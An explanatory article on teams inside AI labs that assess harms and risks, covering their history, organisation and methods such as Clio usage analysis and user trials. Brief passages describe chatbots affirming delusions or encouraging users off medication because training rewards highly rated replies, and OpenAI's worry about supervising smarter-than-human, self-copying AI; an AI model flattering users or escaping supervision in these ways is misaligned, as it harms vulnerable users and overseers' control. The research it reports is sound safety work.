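# Teams inside AI labs that assess the near-term harms and long-run risks of advanced AI

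## What these teams are and how labs came to have them

Several companies that build advanced AI systems also employ people to study how those systems affect the world. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, a group called Societal Impacts measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. Google, its London lab DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have set up groups that do related work since 2016. Their names and duties vary, but all are assessment teams, meaning standing groups inside an AI lab, drawn from several disciplines, that study the effects and risks of the lab's systems.

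Working inside a lab lets staff examine a model before outsiders have it and study how real customers use it. However, their employer has a say over what they publish, as Field (2025) noted of the Anthropic team in *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Their work differs from ordinary performance testing because it also covers a model's effects. For example, where a performance test measures whether a chatbot answers a medical question correctly, an assessment team also examines who asks such questions, what they do with the answers, and whether some people get worse answers than others.

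Content moderation, which enforces the rules of a product already on sale, is the closest work to what these teams do. OpenAI wrote in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that it uses classifiers, programs that sort incoming text, images and audio, to catch forbidden material. In *Help wanted* (2026), Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for jobs aimed at preventing misuse, including an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Such staff stop particular users and requests, while an assessment team studies how common the misuse is and what the filters miss. The two jobs can overlap. Field describes how Societal Impacts researchers and safeguards staff at Anthropic found a network of bots that the company's classifiers had missed. The bots were using the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam.

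Legal compliance staff check whether the company obeys existing rules, whereas an assessment team can study harms that no rule yet covers. Outside evaluators, such as university groups and auditors, have independence that an in-house team lacks, but usually depend on the lab for access.

### Near-term harm and long-run risk

Near-term harms are those that current AI systems cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination, emotional dependence or fraud. One example is what is widely known as "AI psychosis", in which a user typically forms an emotional bond with a chatbot, develops escalating delusions through talking with it and to some degree loses touch with reality.

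A long-run risk is severe or society-wide harm that people expect mainly from more capable future systems, or from effects that build up over years. OpenAI described the extreme case in July 2023, when it announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It said that people may not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

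Some people in these teams dislike the division between near-term and long-run work. Miles Brundage, then on OpenAI's policy team, called it "super overblown" in a 2019 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He argued that both sets of worries plausibly involve the same actors and the same policy steps, and that the split rested on an overconfident belief that AI would be no big deal until it suddenly became a huge one. He has a good point about policy, but the methods are harder to merge, because researchers can study near-term harms by interviewing people whom a chatbot has misled, while the systems behind the long-run risks have not been built.

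Whichever kind of danger a team studies, its members bring different skills. Engineers build measurement tools. Miles McCain, a research engineer at Anthropic, built Clio, which groups conversations with Claude by topic so that staff can see patterns of use while protecting users' privacy. Social scientists know how to survey and interview people, which matters because conversation logs don't show what happens after a user closes the window. Ethicists work on questions that measurement doesn't answer. Google explained in 2018 that it deliberately keeps its AI principles high-level, so someone has to decide how they apply to a given project and what to do when two of them conflict.

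Policy staff carry information between the lab and governments. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, described himself as a translator and told 80,000 Hours that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He said companies usually send someone who understands policy but has little sense of where the technology is going, while their engineers have little idea how Washington or Brussels works.

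### Why labs wanted them, and why critics were suspicious

Labs have practical reasons to do this research themselves. When Anthropic folded Societal Impacts into a larger institute in March 2026, it cited "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Deep Ganguli, who founded Societal Impacts, has told recruits weighing doctoral places at MIT that they could do the research they wanted at Anthropic, alongside engineers, designers and product managers. But outsiders without the lab's information will struggle to check the results.

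Pressure from outside mattered too. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues connect the hiring of in-house ethics experts with the "techlash" of the late 2010s, when scandals such as Cambridge Analytica and the spread of disinformation on social media brought technology executives before the US Congress. Employees also put pressure on their companies. In the 2019 interview, Clark mentioned Google staff who objected to the use of AI in drones, and Microsoft and Amazon staff who objected to facial recognition.

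Existing and expected laws also helped prompt companies to set up these teams. In *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI* (2020), the World Economic Forum drew a parallel between Microsoft's work on AI and its earlier privacy programme, and named the European Union's data protection regulation as the catalyst for the privacy programme. Early commitments on AI were mostly voluntary. Leading labs made safety promises in July 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish safety frameworks.

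These teams can also improve a lab's reputation. Field judged that Societal Impacts had contributed, perhaps more than any other team, to Anthropic's image as the "safe" AI company. This kind of benefit led critics to accuse companies of "ethics washing", which Ali and colleagues, quoting an earlier writer, define as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". A subtler version of the charge is that even when the staff are sincere and the research is real, bringing ethics in-house subordinates ethical debate to the company's interests, and the team's existence protects the company's good name.

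A founding announcement can't show whether a company was sincere in creating its team, because a cynical company would publish much the same text. Cases where a team's concerns conflicted with a product or a contract are better evidence, but there are only a few in the early history.

### From a secret board to three safety teams, 2014 to 2023

The history of these teams begins with a condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on 26 January 2014 that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board for the lab's technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later told The Guardian that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

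Three years after the sale, the public still knew almost nothing about the board. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2016 that it had convened and that its purpose so far was mostly to educate its members, whom the company would not name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board meant for long-term issues should be done well rather than quickly. DeepMind was more open about its separate panel for health projects, whose members were publicly named, unpaid and free to speak in public.

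In October 2017 DeepMind created Ethics & Society, a research unit that was closer to an assessment team. According to Legassick and Harding's *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), it aimed to turn ethical principles into something engineers could apply and to prepare society to foresee and steer the effects of AI. It was to draw on the humanities and social sciences as well as on DeepMind's technical staff. *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (AI Business, 2017) reported that the unit had been in preparation for 18 months and would grow to about 25 people within a year, advised by a group of independent Fellows.

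The unit did not replace the 2014 board, whose membership remained a mystery, as Silicon Republic noted in *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017). According to a commentary from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the unit would probably be an important source of knowledge but could not give independent advice because it was internal. That objection applies to every team of this kind, however good its research.

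Microsoft and Google set up processes for reviewing individual projects. Microsoft dates its Aether Committee, which advises senior leaders on questions AI raises, to 2016 (the World Economic Forum gives 2017). The company later created an Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, its head, called "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether in ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*. Horvitz, in *Aether Committee Microsoft*, dates the office to 2019 and writes that Aether's reviews of sensitive uses had led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and restrict others. This is an insider's account, but a claim that the company gave up business is stronger evidence against the charge of ethics washing than a list of principles.

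Google published seven AI principles in June 2018 and set up a review structure of three groups. One of them, the responsible innovation team, handled daily operations and first assessments. Its staff included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers, and lawyers. Within six months the company reported over 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*, though that count doesn't show how many projects changed as a result. Google later moved the team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*.

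OpenAI publicly limited the release of a model because of worries about its social effects. On 14 February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it would withhold the full model for fear that it could be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment, saying it was not sure the decision was right.

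The experiment became a staged release, in which OpenAI published larger and larger versions and studied the effects between steps. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recorded what happened between releases. Policy staff such as Brundage, Clark and Amanda Askell wrote it with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who had helped build the model.

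They sorted potential abusers into three tiers: unskilled individuals, people able to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers. They also watched online forums for signs of interest. Four outside institutions did research too. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute looked at use by terrorists and extremists. Groups at the Universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting generated text.

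The people monitoring forums found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but saw no real progress towards carrying it out. OpenAI cited this "minimal evidence of misuse" among its reasons for publishing the larger versions. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that the most capable abusers were the hardest to observe, which weakens the finding. They also acknowledged that keeping the model secret would no longer work, since motivated outsiders could replicate it.

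Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had given journalists access to the full model while refusing it to academics, and had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. EFF doubted that any single research organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively. Clark acknowledged that the publicity was deliberate. He compared OpenAI to a lawn mower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by announcing that the mower leaks a little oil, hoping to start a better discussion.

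The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution, and now linked that caution to the expectation that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had left the company, replied that none of the caution rested on that idea (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The record supports his account, at least of his own reasons. On the day of the GPT-2 announcement, he said in the podcast interview that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress.

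Clark later joined Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, and recruited Ganguli from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Ganguli has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and a degree in electrical engineering. He started Societal Impacts around 2021 as a team of one, when Anthropic was a research lab with no product. Esin Durmus joined as the second member in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch. Her first paper there was about whether chatbots' opinions fairly represent the range of views around the world.

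In 2023 OpenAI instead divided the work by type of danger. In July it announced Superalignment, a team for controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In October it added Preparedness, a team for catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed the dangers the team would track: personalised persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

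In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) explained how his new team fitted in with two others. He said Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness worried about "bad people doing bad things with AI". Taken literally, that overlaps with Safety Systems. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* gives a division that is easier to apply: Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness evaluated frontier models, and Superalignment dealt with the possible threats of superintelligence.

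OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in 2024, fits the definition of an assessment team poorly. Its leaders described their task as "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and recruited machine learning experts. They left bias, economic disruption and overreliance on chatbots to other work at the company.

Madry also described a new internal advisory group, with members from the safety teams, research and product, to guide the company's safety decisions. An audience member objected that a panel of only OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry acknowledged the risk of groupthink and said the group would also take outside input, though outside auditing was still "a nascent field".

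## Who works on the teams and where they sit in the company

Everyone on the advisory group that Madry described worked for OpenAI, so how freely they could object depended partly on whom they answered to. This is true of any assessment team, and the team's place in the company also affects how early its members see a new model and which executives hear from them. Anthropic has a research unit under one of its founders, and Google DeepMind has a central responsibility group that works alongside councils of senior staff. Microsoft has both a company-wide office and staff in its product groups. Since mid-2026, OpenAI has spread its risk specialists across its research organisation.

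### Anthropic's research unit under a co-founder

In December 2025 the Societal Impacts team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000, according to Field. Most came from universities and nonprofits, and their backgrounds had little in common. Esin Durmus was interested in computer science, linguistics and how people sway each other's opinions online. Kunal Handa studied how babies learn concepts before moving on to AI's economic effects and students' use of Claude. Saffron Huang has a degree in applied mathematics and computer science, with minors in government and German, according to her Knight First Amendment Institute page. She had worked at DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, and co-founded a nonprofit that tries to make AI development more democratic.

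Ganguli calls this "team science", meaning that people with different training work on the same problem. At Stanford he had sometimes struggled to get colleagues to work this way. He thinks people at universities tend to work on different problems from others who share their training.

Ganguli spoke to executives more than anyone else on the team did. He met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, once a month, and they often discussed how the team could have more effect on Anthropic's products. But he didn't talk regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. Executives rarely assigned the team's projects, so the researchers had a lot of freedom, but colleagues didn't always know what they were working on.

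Most of the team wanted Anthropic to use their research more in training its models and in products such as the Claude chatbot. Yet Ganguli told Field that he had never felt unsupported by the leadership. Both can be true, because executives can let a team study and publish what it likes without changing the product in response.

The team had wide but incomplete access to data. Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, let the researchers see what people were doing with Claude. However, until September 2025 they published only on consumer use, not on use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

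On 11 March 2026 Anthropic placed the team in a larger unit, the Anthropic Institute. The Institute also includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute began with about 30 people. Anthropic described them as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists.

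Three of the founding hires show how broad the Institute's work was meant to be. Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind and a fellow at Yale Law School, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek took leave from his economics chair at the University of Virginia to study how AI could reshape economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect Anthropic's economics research to the training of its models.

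Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads the Institute, had been Anthropic's head of public policy for more than five years. Sarah Heck took over that department, which remains separate. The split makes sense because the policy department promotes the company's positions on matters such as export controls, while the Institute is supposed to report its findings even when they are awkward.

Clark has easier access to the company's leaders than Ganguli had, so he can get a finding heard. Around the time of the launch he talked to Amodei about transparency, and they agreed that it mattered even when it caused public relations problems. But Clark also has a large stake in the company's success, which gives him reason to hope that findings aren't too damaging. He told Field that Anthropic regards its safety work, including research on its own systems, as "not a cost center but a profit center", because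 customers buy from companies they trust. Under the share listing planned in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together would control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

The Institute has no guaranteed share of the company's computing power. Clark said Anthropic reserves computing for the main training of its new models and allocates the rest week by week, according to "what seems most important". He didn't expect conflicts. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised its Superalignment team a fixed 20%, which gave outsiders a figure to hold the company to.

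Two months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Institute. It covers the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how society can withstand them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The Frontier Red Team works on many of the questions about threats, and Societal Impacts focuses on how AI changes the people and institutions that use it. The Institute also funds four-month fellowships for people who want to work on these questions with its staff.

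Anthropic wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It gave the example of cyber threat analysis, which feeds into Project Glasswing, a company initiative, and can change how Anthropic releases its technology. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to become an important input for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped develop the agenda. The trust is meant to be an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and it can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. This could give researchers a way to reach people above the executives, although choosing directors is a slow way to influence any particular launch.

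On 1 December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page still listed the Institute's three component teams (Economics, the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts) separately, next to groups such as Alignment and Interpretability. The Institute therefore looks more like an umbrella over the three teams than a full merger.

Their duties have become more specific. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, that group now covers cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and builds prototype defences as well as looking for dangers. The economists fund outside research as well as doing their own, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page. Anthropic says the results of Societal Impacts' work now include changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. The team's members asked for something close to this in December 2025, but Anthropic's description doesn't show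 how often their findings change a product.

### Central groups at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind gives a larger role to senior staff who review other people's projects. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) describes an internal review group called the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluated research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. Its co-chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility.

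A separate AGI Safety Council analysed the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recommended safety measures. The company defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led the council. The two councils worked closely together and advised the research and product teams.

Like Clark at Anthropic, Legg is a founder and can presumably get the chief executive's attention. Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, can move people and money. But both have other large jobs and are unlikely to spend weeks interviewing users or testing a model themselves, so the councils depend on full-time staff to find problems and raise them.

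Dragan and colleagues wrote mostly about technical work, such as restricting access to dangerous capabilities and using one AI system to monitor another. They mentioned bias and harmful content only briefly, which is natural in an article on AGI safety, so we learn more from it about the machine learning side of the organisation than about its social scientists or ethicists. They gave no headcount. Legg, who co-wrote the article, ran the council it describes.

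Microsoft's arrangement has more layers. The company has a central Office of Responsible AI, which Crampton has led, the Aether Committee, and staff in its product groups who work on responsible AI. This suits a company that puts AI into many different products, because a central office would struggle to know all of them well. Staff in a product group can learn about a planned feature while colleagues are still designing it, and the central office can apply the same rules to every group.

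This arrangement is weakest where product groups have to refer problems to the central office. An employee whose promotion depends on a product manager may hesitate to refer a problem the manager considers minor, and the office can only review cases it knows about. Horvitz's account of customer deals that Microsoft declined or restricted suggests that central review had some effect when cases did reach the office.

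### Specialists inside OpenAI's research organisation

Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to an executive who also oversees research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a staff memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety, according to a Wired report cited in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, the department that had carried out OpenAI's evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

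The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for this work.

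How independent these specialists are depends on who manages them. The Next Web placed them "inside the teams shipping the product", while OpenAI's statement puts them under the head of safety. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a specialist can work with model builders every day and still have a safety manager who sets her priorities and decides her promotion. That would give her some protection from the people whose launch she might delay. The conflict between safety and speed would then arise higher up, at Glaese's level.

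The specialists' fields of biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all concern severe risks from very capable models, which are only part of what an assessment team might study. OpenAI has also employed people who studied social effects, but Hitzig left after the company decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, has left too. Others there may still do such work, but in December 2025 Field found no direct counterpart to Societal Impacts at OpenAI.

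She found none at Meta or at Anthropic's other big competitors either. Nearly every major AI company did have a safety team for obvious harms such as scams and bioweapons, so the difference was in how much the teams covered. Meta may well have staff who study parts of what Societal Impacts studies, without one team responsible for all of it. Field named only OpenAI and Meta as competitors in her comparison, so it is weak evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. How those labs organise such work is an open question, and they may have people doing it.

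### How one finding would fare

To see what difference these arrangements make, suppose a lab plans to launch a new chatbot in six weeks. It is more likely than the old one to encourage users who say they have stopped taking their psychiatric medication. The cause is a training step that rewards the replies people rate most highly. Changing that step would fix the problem but make the chatbot less popular in trials.

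A specialist who works beside the model builders might notice this five weeks before launch. She would know which training step had changed and could ask a colleague to try a different version, which would take fairly little work at that stage. But if her manager is responsible for the launch, he has a reason to keep asking for more tests. She also has to work with the same people on the next model. If she gives way, people outside the group may never learn about the disagreement.

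A researcher in a separate unit might not see the problem until she receives a nearly finished version a week before the launch, or might learn of it months later from records of real conversations. Her finding would then be much less welcome, because the lab would have to delay the launch or change a product that people already use. However, her manager doesn't need the launch to go ahead on time, and he can take the finding to the chief executive or press to publish it.

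At Anthropic, Clark could raise the finding with Amodei directly. At Google DeepMind, someone would have to bring it to a council, whose senior members could get it taken seriously if they heard about it in time. A Microsoft employee in a product group would see it early because she works there, and she could also appeal to a central office with its own rules if she was willing to bypass her manager.

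OpenAI's arrangement could work well here, because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety and could have the training step changed without persuading another department. But she would also weigh the harm against the delay alone, whereas in a company with separate heads of research and safety, the two would have to debate it. It also isn't clear who would bring her the finding. Another safety team would have to handle it, because encouraging someone to stop taking medication isn't a cyberattack, a biological threat or a case of AI self-improvement.

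The Next Web made a reasonable case for placing specialists near the builders. Warnings filed with a central team can go unheeded, and many security organisations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for that reason. But it also pointed out that no single team at OpenAI now has a complete overview. Under the old structure, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to a named team that was responsible for the decision, so they knew whom to question even when the team got it wrong.

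Anthropic has tried to get some of the benefits of working close to other teams while keeping a separate unit. Hitzig's job linking the economists to model training is one example. The Societal Impacts researchers sat a couple of rows of desks away from the trust and safety staff and shared a chat channel with them for passing on concerns. In late 2024 the researchers built the tools to test how people might misuse Claude in elections and ran regular analyses. The trust and safety staff used the results to decide what to work on first.

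That cooperation went smoothly at least partly because the safety team wanted the results. Cooperation on the medication finding would be harder, since nobody responsible for the launch had asked for the finding and acting on it would make the product somewhat less popular. Closeness helps most with problems that are easy to fix early. When a finding threatens a launch, it matters more who manages the researcher and whether that manager can reach someone who can stop the launch.

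### What the headcounts show

The teams are small, according to figures from Anthropic and reporters. Nine people are less than 0.5% of a company of more than 2,000. The Institute's staff of about 30 made up at most 1.5% of Anthropic at launch, since the company already had more than 2,000 employees the previous December.

That share may well be falling, even if the Institute is growing quickly. Clark expected its staff to double every year for the foreseeable future, but Anthropic as a whole has grown faster. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which means it doubled about every eight and a half months. If the Institute had grown exactly as Clark expected, it would have had about 44 people by the end of September, or 0.8%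 of the company.

A lab can have a low share without neglecting the subject. The Institute's headcount leaves out Anthropic's alignment researchers and the staff who enforce its rules. Axios found Anthropic advertising about as many misuse-prevention jobs as the Institute had staff when it began. Labs are even harder to compare with each other, because they may differ on whether to count a product employee who spends a day a week on safety reviews.

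A team's size is also a poor guide to its influence. The small Societal Impacts team produced Clio, which staff across Anthropic now use and which became an important part of the company's safety monitoring. A much larger group without access to unreleased models or real conversations might have achieved less. But most of the nine said they had too little time and too few resources. Alex Tamkin, who has since moved to the alignment team, described having to talk to 12 people and fix 20 errors to get a single report out.

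Headcounts can also miss a major change in how a company works. When OpenAI moved its catastrophic risk work into other teams, nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web. The number of people doing that work could have been the same in June and August, even though their managers had changed.

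## How the teams assess harms from systems in use

Assessment teams use software to analyse records of real use, because a group the size of Societal Impacts can't read millions of conversations. They also run experiments with volunteers, try to provoke harmful answers before other people do, and use frameworks to decide which effects of a product are worth measuring.

### Usage studies

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out step by step how Anthropic's tool sorts a large sample of conversations.

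A language model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Ordinary code records simpler ones, such as the number of messages. Clio then converts each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a set number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

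Next, a model looks at sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a short summary for the group. Clio arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can open a broad heading, such as writing assistance, and work down to a narrower one, such as help with a dark comedy. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Four rules protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation, and later out of the group summaries. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a summary of three people's chats could identify them even without their names. A model then checks the remaining summaries and deletes any group whose summary still contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which disputes how well these protections work, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum group size.

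Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy on real conversations is probably lower, because the team generated the test conversations from set categories and real ones can change topic partway through. The team also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

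Clio's main advantage is that staff don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. The team compared Clio's groups of conversations with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. For this kind of safety investigation, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

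But Clio works only from conversations, so it can't show what a user intended or did next. It also looks for patterns across many chats, so it's a poor way to find a single person planning something terrible.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study how often Claude might lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. These harms are harder to define than spam. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured the potential for these harms rather than the harms themselves.

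The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. For false beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass counted as mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs, and about one in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second each day. The potential for harm was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development. Software made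 up about 40% of use, so an average over all conversations understates the potential for harm in subjects such as relationships.

The ratings are less reliable than they appear from these figures. Sharma and colleagues reported that over 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one step of a human's. That is an easy test on a four-step scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would come within one step on every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate. The screening model also wrongly discarded a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

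In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Labs still rely heavily on human feedback in training, so a lab that rewards what users like in the moment could make these problems worse. A few users later told Claude that they regretted sending a message it had written for them. Others may have felt the same regret without mentioning it, so the study probably undercounts actual harm.

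Interviews can provide some of the information missing from the logs. Anthropic has built an interviewing tool, and almost 81,000 people in 159 countries have used it to describe how AI has affected them. The participants were all volunteers, though, so people who had given up on Claude in frustration are probably underrepresented.

In spring 2026, three outside research groups designed and ran their own studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) identifies them as a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their studies partly answer the objection that nobody outside a lab can check its findings, although Anthropic chose the groups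 and still controls the data.

### Sociotechnical evaluation

Unlike usage studies, which look at what people do with a product, a sociotechnical evaluation starts with a possible harm and works out what would have to happen, in the model and among the people around it, for the harm to occur. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) borrowed this approach from safety engineering, where experts had learned that testing every part of a complex system separately doesn't prove that the whole is safe.

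A group at Google DeepMind divided the work of assessing harms into three layers. At the capability layer, a team tests the model, including its outputs and training data. At the human interaction layer, it studies how people use the model and how the model affects them. At the systemic impact layer, it studies effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

A team studying misinformation can measure how often a model gets facts wrong by asking it questions with known answers. To find out whether the errors mislead anyone, it has to show people the answers, because the result may depend on who they are and whether the product labels machine-written text. Damage to public knowledge also depends on conditions outside the product, such as whether a country has fact-checkers whom people trust. A model that people believe without question could therefore do more harm than a less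 accurate one used by specialists who check every answer.

The result is evidence about one harm at three scales, which somebody then has to judge against a standard such as "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that neither this judgement nor the earlier choice of what to measure is ever neutral. The approach is weakest at the systemic layer, because a team often can't observe a model's effects on society until after the release. Before then, it has to rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies.

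A review by Weidinger and colleagues in October 2023 covered all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of. Most tested capability, and few assessed human interaction or systemic impact. This is probably partly because a lab can rerun an automatic test on each new model overnight, while a study of people takes weeks. Three-quarters covered text, four evaluations covered audio and none covered video. Even the 83 evaluations of stereotyping and similar harms focused on a few traits, such as gender, and left gaps on age, religion and disability.

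Later work has filled part of the gap at the human interaction layer, mainly for emotional effects. Researchers have run several month-long trials, and studies like Sharma and colleagues' cover far more conversations than anyone could examine in 2023. But the field still lacks common standards. When Anthropic launched a $5 million grant programme for independent evaluations of users' wellbeing, it acknowledged that the industry was still working out how models should behave in emotional conversations.

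Progress in assessing systemic impact is harder to see. Anthropic's economists contribute by tracking AI's effects on jobs. But researchers can't determine from conversation logs or four-week trials whether friendships weaken in a country where millions of people confide in chatbots.

### Experiments with users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that advanced voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of ChatGPT's effect on emotional wellbeing. The feature, introduced in May 2024, had a humanlike voice that sighed, paused for breath and flirted during a live demonstration.

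OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then ran two studies side by side. One, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combined an analysis of over 3 million conversations with a survey that received 4,076 responses. The researchers used classifiers to look for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". For most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, any given sign appeared rarely or never, but for a small number, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

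The other study was a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine conditions. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

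Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. By the end of the trial they were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence about the effect of chatbots, because the trial had no group that went without them, and a holiday or a change of season could have caused both.

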